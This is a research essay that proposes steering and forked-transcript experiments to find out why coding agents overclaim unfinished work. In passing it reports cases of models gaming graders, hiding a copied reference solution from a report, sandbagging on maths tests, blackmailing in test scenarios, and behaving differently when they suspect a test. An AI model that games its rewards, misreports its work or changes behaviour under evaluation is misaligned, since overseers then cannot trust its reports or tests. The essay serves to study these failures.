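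### Unspoken awareness of the grader

Anthropic's system cards contain the most relevant internal evidence on rewards. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from reinforcement learning and translated the activations at 50 random tokens in each into written descriptions. A classifier judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, it found such reasoning even though the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. In 0.5% of all episodes, including those whose prompts did mention grading, the model appeared to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader.

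Anthropic calls this evidence preliminary and doesn't trust it to give precise rates. The 5% could be too low, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample. If reasoning about the grader took up 1% of an episode's tokens, a 50-token sample would include none of it about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). The figures are also averages over training and may not describe the finished model.

The later card adds a causal test, which Anthropic ran on another version of the model that differs in important ways from the final Mythos 5. Højmark and colleagues cite the test as a result about Fable 5. Awareness of the grader grew during training and was most common in coding environments where Anthropic thought a model could most easily exploit the grader.

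To steer against this awareness, Anthropic built directions from pairs of short prompts. One prompt said that the assistant was writing code, and the other added, for example, that it was in training and would be graded. Steering against these directions lowered the model's reward. It also reduced how much the model flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, and declared that it had followed the user's instructions. The content of its solutions changed much less.

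This is good evidence that a representation of the grader can influence how a model describes its work, which the reward-seeking explanation requires. But that influence could increase or reduce overclaims, depending on what the model expects the grader to like. A model that writes for its grader may declare that it has followed instructions, which resembles an overclaim if the declaration is false, or flag a judgment call, which resembles an admission.

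Anthropic found little awareness of graders in transcripts from its own staff's use of the model. If this holds for other users, active reward-seeking may explain fewer overclaims in ordinary work than in tests, where the model has more reason to suspect a grader. When Anthropic edited training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common but awareness of the grader fell only modestly, so something else in the prompts must also affect these habits.

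One transcript links such awareness directly to a misleading report. A coding agent found the reference solution to its task in the project's history and used it, which the task did not forbid. It justified its choices as ordinary engineering, and its final report never mentioned the solution. A tool that translates the model's activations into text described reasoning that "must appear as 'good engineering practice'". The model seems to have been hiding something from its grader, but this is a single example that Anthropic selected, and the tool sometimes invents things.

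### Steering the agent as it writes its report

Researchers studying overclaims could combine these methods. They could learn separate directions for reader approval, grader reward and the agent's own plan, then subtract each one from the agent's activations while it writes its final report.

The directions should come from tasks unrelated to reporting completed work. For reader approval, researchers could compare runs in which a model softens its feedback on a poem to please the poet with runs in which it gives its honest view. For grader reward, they could compare runs in which it adopts a coding style because a grader scores it with runs in which it uses that style for another reason. For the plan, they could have a model plan a holiday, change some of the bookings, and then describe the itinerary. They could then compare descriptions that follow the original plan with those that match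 the actual bookings.

Subtracting a direction learned by comparing overclaims with honest reports would probably reduce overclaims whichever explanation was right, so a reduction would not show which explanation is correct. An instruction to list every unread file might also reduce overclaims regardless of their cause.

Each direction first has to work on new examples of its own task. Subtracting the approval direction should make feedback on poems franker, for example. The researchers would then take a frozen transcript of the unfinished file review and steer only while the model generates the final report. The explanations predict these effects on the rate of overclaims:

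| Direction subtracted | Approval-seeking | Reward-seeking | Completion bias, as a habit | Plan commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader approval | Fewer | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Grader reward | Little change | Fewer | Little change | Little change |
| Own plan | Little change | Little change | Little change | Fewer |

The baseline for each effect should be the rate of overclaims when a random direction is subtracted, not the rate without steering. An agent with several motives could show more than one effect, and the three effects need not add up to the total rate of overclaims.

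A habit of claiming completion is hard to confirm this way, because it predicts that none of the directions will have an effect, and a failed experiment would give the same result. Jain and colleagues found that a model can keep behaving the same way after researchers remove a direction, because it holds the information elsewhere. The study should therefore also add each direction to transcripts where the agent usually admits the gap. If adding the approval direction produced overclaims but subtracting it didn't prevent them, the experiment would show that a wish for approval can cause overclaims, but not that it normally does. Like the test of beliefs, this method would also need checking on model organisms.

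Anthropic already has a suitable set of transcripts, which it uses to test how honestly models summarise their work. These are coding transcripts that contain clear failures, such as failing tests, and in which the original model misled the user. Anthropic asks the model under test to describe the state of the work. Earlier Claude models also misled the user in more than half of these cases, while Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did so much less often. But the model under test didn't write these transcripts, so any plan in them isn't its own. Researchers outside the large developers could run the study on open-weight models.

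### Controls for the steering study

Pushing activations in any direction can change what a model writes, so the study needs several random directions of the same size as the tested ones. Anthropic makes control directions from irrelevant sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". In its tests of Opus 4.8, steering to suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated increased deception and important omissions. The control directions generally moved behaviour the same way, though less, and one reduced the model's remarks about being tested about as much as the real directions did. Researchers who used only one control could easily mistake the effect of disturbing the activations for an effect of motive.

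Steering can also damage a model's abilities. In the Opus 4.8 tests, every direction made the output measurably worse, and Anthropic excluded one control from part of its analysis because the output was so degraded. For Mythos 5, Anthropic steered at a tenth of that strength and found negligible damage. An agent that has lost track of its work might stop overclaiming because it can no longer write a coherent report, or it might fail to mention a gap because it has forgotten it. Researchers should therefore ask the steered model how many files it opened. If it can no longer give the correct answer, 25, a change in its reports is weak evidence about its motive.

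A direction might change how honest or confident the model is in general. Subtracting an "approval" direction could reduce overclaims just by making the model more hesitant. Transcripts in which the agent did read all 40 files would reveal this, because a hesitant model would start to doubt true claims too. Researchers could also learn separate directions for honesty and confidence and remove the overlap. If u is the honesty direction, scaled to length 1, then

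w′ = w − (w·u)u

is what remains of the approval direction. If w′ still reduces overclaims, this honesty direction can't account for the whole effect. Genadi and colleagues found only limited overlap between their direction for sycophancy and directions that others had found for truthfulness, so there may be plenty left to test.

The hardest problem is that a direction may track the topic of a text rather than the model's motive. A "grader" direction learned from prompts that mention grading may respond to any text about exams, and an "approval" direction may respond to friendly language. Anthropic had this problem with one of its directions for evaluation awareness, which also seems to make the model friendlier and more conversational. Researchers could test a direction on text about a grader the model has no reason to please, such as one in a news story about schools. A direction that tracks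 the motive should score low on that text, so a high score would suggest that it tracks the topic.

Comparing different methods also helps, though their results may disagree. Anthropic measured awareness of being evaluated with probes, translated activations and direct questions, and the results correlated positively but only weakly. In test scenarios based on real coding sessions, probe scores were similar to those from actual use, but the other two measures of awareness were markedly higher than in actual use. Anthropic can't tell whether the methods measure different kinds of awareness or are noisy. The same doubt would apply to a probe for approval-seeking until its scores predicted how reports change when the reader changes.

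## An experiment that tests all three explanations together

The best experiment would vary the agent's reader, its reward and its plan together, because one cause can hide the effect of another. No published study appears to have done this, so the design below is a proposal. Its rates are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

### Many reports on the same work

Researchers take the transcript of the unfinished 40-file review, cut it off just before the final report, and generate many reports from copies of it. The work is the same in every copy, so differences between the reports can't come from the work.

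At this point the agent could still request a tool instead of writing its report, and some copies might open the other 15 files. If that happened more often with one reader than with another, the remaining reports would no longer be comparable. Every copy therefore ends with a message saying that the tools are now off and asking for a final report, including how the agent scoped its review. The message gives the agent an excuse for not having opened the other files, so it may lower all the rates. Running a small group of copies without the message would show whether it does.

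Researchers also use the closing message to name the reader and state what the grader scores. The plan comes earlier in the transcript, so they change it there.

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Reader | A user who hopes to ship the program tonight; a user who asks what remains unread; a log that nobody will read |
| Scoring | An automatic grader scores how complete the review is; it scores how accurately the report discloses gaps |
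| Plan | The agent's own; the same plan, attributed to another agent; neutral text of equal length |

These versions make 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. The automatic grader scores the report even when no person will read it.

The main outcome is the share of misleading reports. Researchers should also count overclaims and omissions separately, because a change might only turn one into the other. A judge model can compare each report with a list of the files the agent opened, as in OverclaimBench, but researchers should hide which combination produced the report. A line such as "good luck with tonight's release" would reveal it. Woolford and Suzuki dealt with a similar problem by removing revealing words, shuffling the outputs and giving them to three separate copies of Claude Opus to score.

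### What each explanation predicts

The table covers eight of the 18 combinations. "High" means the agent misleads about as often as in the first row. A star marks a low rate that more than one explanation predicts. Reward-seeking and completion bias again have separate columns.

| Reader | Grader scores | Plan | Approval-seeking | Reward-seeking | Completion bias, as a habit | Plan commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
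| Hopeful | Completion | Own | High | High | High | High |
| Asks for gaps | Completion | Own | Low | High | High | High |
| Hopeful | Disclosure | Own | High | Low | High | High |
| Hopeful | Completion | Neutral text | High | High | High | Low |
| Asks for gaps | Disclosure | Own | Low* | Low* | High | High |
| Asks for gaps | Completion | Neutral text | Low* | High | High | Low* |
| Hopeful | Disclosure | Neutral text | High | Low* | High | Low* |
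| Asks for gaps | Disclosure | Neutral text | Low* | Low* | High | Low* |

The combinations that differ from the first row in only one factor separate the explanations best. The last row is the most important test of completion bias, because reports should stay misleading there only if the cause is a habit.

A high rate in the last row could also mean that the agent ignored the changes or had lost track of its work. Researchers can check by asking extra copies of the agent who the reader is, what the grader scores and how many files the agent opened. They could also have some copies write down that number just before the report. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model that often cheated by writing the answers to a validation set into its code. The model stopped when the software made it note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The essay presents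 this as a sign of poor judgment rather than deliberate cheating. If writing down the count also stopped the overclaims, the agent had probably not been consulting its record.

An agent may disclose more to a user who asks for gaps simply because it is following a request, which weakens the comparison between the two users. The unread log contains no such request, so a lower rate of premature success claims there would be better evidence of approval-seeking. Attributing the plan to another agent tests whether authorship matters, and comparing the plan with neutral text tests whether it has any effect.

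### How many reports the experiment needs

Suppose the agent misleads the hopeful user 60% of the time, and researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 45% with another reader. With independent reports, the usual formula for the number needed per reader is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). This gives

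n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225 ≈ 170.

Each report combines one reader, one scoring rule and one version of the plan, so the same reports can be used for all three comparisons. The experiment uses 29 reports per combination, or 522 in total, which gives 174 for each reader, 174 for each version of the plan and 261 for each scoring rule. Three separate experiments would need about 1,360 reports in total.

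But reports from the same transcript are not independent. A confusing file listing in a transcript, for example, may make all of its reports wrong. If each transcript supplies 10 reports, all for the same reader, with a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number of reports needed grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, from 170 to 476 per reader.

Adding more samples at each fork can bring diminishing returns. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses forks to train coding agents, doubling the number of samples at each fork improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 21%, compared with the 41% expected if sampling were the only source of noise.

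Using every transcript in all 18 combinations is more efficient, because each transcript then serves as its own comparison. The 522 reports could come from 29 transcripts. But the effect of the reader may vary between transcripts. If that effect had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the experiment would need about 43 transcripts and 774 reports. A single transcript could never be enough, because even thousands of reports from it would give a precise answer only for that transcript.

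### Reading main effects and interactions

A factor's *main effect* is its average effect across the versions of the other factors. An *interaction* occurs when one factor's effect depends on another. The next table shows three invented agents that mislead equally often to begin with. It leaves out the scoring rule to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Effects add up | Either cause is enough | Both causes are needed |
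|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful user, own plan | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Hopeful user, neutral text | 40% | 55% | 20% |
| User asks for gaps, own plan | 45% | 55% | 20% |
| User asks for gaps, neutral text | 25% | 10% | 20% |

When the effects add up, the plan raises the rate by 20 points with either user. When either cause is enough, the plan adds 5 points with the hopeful user and 45 with the other user, for a main effect of 25. When both causes are needed, it adds 40 points with the hopeful user and none with the other, for a main effect of 20. The main effects are nearly the same, although the causes combine differently in each of the three agents.

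The interaction shows the difference:

interaction = (plan's effect with the hopeful user) − (plan's effect with the user who asks for gaps).

It is 0 when the effects add up, 5 − 45 = −40 points when either cause is enough, and 40 − 0 = +40 points when both are needed.

The causes' shares need not add up to 100%. When both causes are needed, removing the plan prevents 40 of the 60 points, or two thirds of the misleading reports. Changing the reader also prevents two thirds. The shares add up to 133% because most of these reports needed both causes and so count toward both shares. When either cause alone is enough, removing one prevents only 8% of the misleading reports, but removing both prevents 83%.

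Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many reports as detecting a main effect of the same size. With 522 reports, researchers would probably notice a 40-point interaction between the reader and the plan but could easily miss one of 15 points. If hardly any reports mislead the user who asks for gaps, removing the plan can't lower the rate much further, and this can look like an interaction. A starting rate of around 60% leaves room for more than one change to lower it.

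### Finding out why the agent stopped

Every report in this experiment comes after the agent has stopped reading, so the experiment can't show why it stopped. A companion experiment would restart the agent earlier, for example after file 15, and leave its tools on. Researchers would vary the same three factors and record how many files the agent opened and what it reported.

The overall rate of misleading reports on unfinished work is then

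P(stops early and misleads) = P(stops early) × P(misleads, given that it stopped early).

A change can move these two parts in opposite directions. Suppose half of the agents with a plan stop early and 60% of those mislead the user, so 30% of all runs with a plan are misleading. Without the plan, 80% might stop early because nothing reminds them to continue, and 45% of those might mislead the user, which is 36% of all runs without a plan. Removing the plan would then make agents more honest about unfinished reviews, but more users would be misled overall.

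*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) uses the same split to study agents that act without permission and then misreport it. Preventing the forbidden action reduced false reports more reliably than any intervention tested at the reporting stage. Getting agents to finish their work might similarly help users more than changing how they write reports, though an unfinished review is much less serious than a forbidden action.

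The companion experiment could also test whether agents stop early to avoid effort. *Model Incrimination*, which sets out a method for finding the motives behind bad behaviour, concludes that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it tends to prefer actions that take less effort. Researchers could make the unread files short in some runs and long in others. An agent that avoids effort should stop early less often when the files are short.

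The reports from this experiment are harder to compare because the changes also affect which runs stop early. The same problem arose when Smyth and colleagues required or forbade subagents. Researchers could avoid it by freezing every run that stopped early, undoing the change and generating reports with the same closing message. The agents would then all be writing under the same conditions, so any remaining difference would come from the work in the transcripts.

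Restarting an agent with working tools takes some care. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) resets the code to its starting state before each replay and keeps details such as the time zone and terminal width constant. It also requires any inserted tool result to be genuine. To learn what would have happened if the agent had opened file 26, researchers must open that file and insert its real contents. If they made up plausible contents, they would be testing the effect of a false tool result.

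### When a scoring statement works as an instruction

Telling an agent that the grader scores accurate disclosure also tells it what to write, so an obedient agent would disclose more even if it were indifferent to its score. Models can treat this kind of text as an instruction. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which documentation explained what would happen if a model scored too well on maths problems. DeepSeek R1 often treated this as an instruction to underperform.

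Two control groups would help. One group of copies would be told to say accurately which files the agent opened, with no mention of scoring. The other would be told that a different team's grader rewards accurate disclosure but will not score this report. If reports change as much in this second group as they do when the grader will score them, the agent is reacting to the words and not to a reward. Only a larger change than in both control groups would be good evidence of reward-seeking.

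The plain instruction may do less than expected. *Trilemma* (2026) studied agents that communicated on behalf of employees. Agents told never to lie on the employee's behalf made 28 false claims, compared with 30 without that instruction. Their reasoning changed much more. They acknowledged that a claim was false before sending it in 12 of the 28 cases, compared with 21 of the 30. Counting only the acknowledged lies would have wrongly suggested that the instruction nearly halved the problem, so the experiment has to measure what the agent reports, not its reasoning.

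The agent might also disbelieve the scoring statement or treat it as a trap. Changing the agent's beliefs through training, as Højmark and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem but requires far more resources.

### Changing the plan and nothing else

Deleting a plan can also delete information the agent needs. If only the plan says that there are 40 files, an agent without it may mistakenly believe that it has finished, so the user's request should give the total in every version. The neutral text could describe what the folders are for, as long as it doesn't hint at how much the agent has read. The best transcripts to use have few later remarks that hint at the plan, such as "15 files to go".

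Handwritten replacements may be unreliable. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) found that edits to a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects compared with *resampling*, in which researchers generate new text from the model and keep a version with the property they want. A model may also recognise that it didn't write the inserted text. Woolford and Suzuki cite evidence that some models can tell their own outputs from text inserted as if they had written it.

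Researchers could instead rerun the planning step until the model writes notes about the folders and no plan. The rest of the transcript would still come from an agent that had planned to read everything, and might fit the new notes awkwardly. Resampling the rest as well would solve this, but then the work would differ between versions. It seems better to keep the work fixed and use several different neutral texts. If the result depends heavily on which text the agent sees, it may not be due to the plan.

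The agent can also recreate a missing plan, for instance by reasoning "I was going to read all 40" just before it writes the report. Macar measures how many rounds of resampling it takes to remove an idea completely. Here it would be enough to count how often the agent restates the plan in the neutral-text version. If it usually does, a small effect is only weak evidence against plan commitment.

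Giving the whole transcript to a fresh agent and asking it to write the report, though a more obvious test of commitment, would change far more than commitment. The fresh agent is closer to a reviewer than an author, and has no poor work of its own to defend. It may also see less of the transcript without the experimenter noticing. For example, Pi, the coding program in Woolford and Suzuki's study, includes the reasoning from earlier messages only if the name of the model that wrote them matches the current model's name, so changing the model could remove that reasoning.

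Woolford and Suzuki avoided this problem when they had GPT-6.1 Terra continue the session that Qwen had written. They compared Terra's runs only with other Terra runs, so the session was equally unfamiliar to the model in both groups. For the same reason, the proposed experiment changes only who wrote the plan and keeps the rest of the agent's own transcript.

### Agents that suspect a test

Many current models show awareness that they may be in a test, and this may change what they report. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

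The reader can affect how often an agent suspects a test, so suspicion might change the differences between versions of the experiment, not just raise or lower all the rates. In simulated sales tasks in *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), a model raised the possibility of a test in 25% of monitored episodes and 10% of unmonitored ones. In a set of type-checking tasks, the figures were 16% and 17%. Suppose that a user who asks for gaps raises suspicion by 15 percentage points compared with the hopeful user, and that a suspicious agent misleads 40 points less often. That alone would lower the rate of misleading reports by 0.15 × 40 = 6 points, without any approval-seeking.

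It is unclear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies that added or removed thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning. One found that these edits changed how often the model took covert actions, while another found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

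The latest models may also differ from their immediate predecessors. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test that added one line to a task, saying that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative and come from a single task, which was an obvious trap.

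An agent's behavior in a test may depend more on what it thinks the test measures than on whether it suspects it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, so suspicion doesn't automatically make an agent better behaved. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured changed the results substantially, for the better if the description was correct and for the worse if it was wrong.

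This is a particular problem for the scoring factor, because telling an agent that the grader scores disclosure suggests that the test is about honesty. Researchers could keep the scoring rule fixed and tell some copies of the agent that the test is about code review and others that it is about honest reporting. If this changed the reports as much as the scoring rule did, the experiment would show that the agent responds to the purpose of a test, but not necessarily that it wants a high score.

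Searching the agent's text for suspicion that it is being tested will miss most cases. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. It would be better to ask the agent, in a separate copy of each transcript, how likely it is that the situation is a test, and compare the answers across versions. The question can't affect the agent's reports, because those come from other copies.

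Excluding reports from agents that suspect they are in a simulation would also be a mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. If agents use suspicion as an excuse in this way, excluding the suspicious ones would remove some of the behaviour under study.

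The best remedy is probably to make the experiment look more like ordinary work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* does this by starting from real conversations, with identifying details removed, and keeping their opening context fixed. Frozen transcripts could likewise come from real reviews that agents left unfinished. The closing message would still be artificial, so it should resemble the notes that users of that software write.

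### How close published experiments come

The closest published experiment is in Fayyazi and colleagues' study of four open-weight models. Just before the agent's report, they added one message, such as a neutral request, a reminder or the true log of what the agent had done. They also sampled several reports from the same point, some honest and some false, and used the differences between the honest and false ones to build steering directions.

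Their results suggest that missing information is a minor cause, at least in their setting. Among agents that acted without permission and then asked for it, inserting the true log lowered the share of false reports only from 80% to 71%. None of the added messages changed who would read the report or what a grader would reward, and the researchers did not vary the agent's plan. Their agents were also misreporting a forbidden action rather than an unfinished job.

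Woolford and Suzuki's study comes closest to this experiment in its use of a real session. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran 35 copies for each main condition, enough to distinguish a 40% rate from a 70% rate with 80% power. But they used only one session and did not measure whether reports were true.

Macar resampled reasoning rather than reports. In scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did. The same could be true of overclaims. An agent might write in its reasoning that the user will be pleased, yet make the same false claim in copies of the run where that thought never appears.

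Anthropic has automated part of this process with a system called CHIVE. It looks for unexpected behaviour in existing transcripts, proposes an explanation, then edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. It has run thousands of these investigations. Anthropic relies on the measured effects of the edits and does not treat the explanations as established, however convincing they sound. A system like this could find unfinished reviews in real sessions and test different closing messages before anyone ran the full set of 18 combinations.
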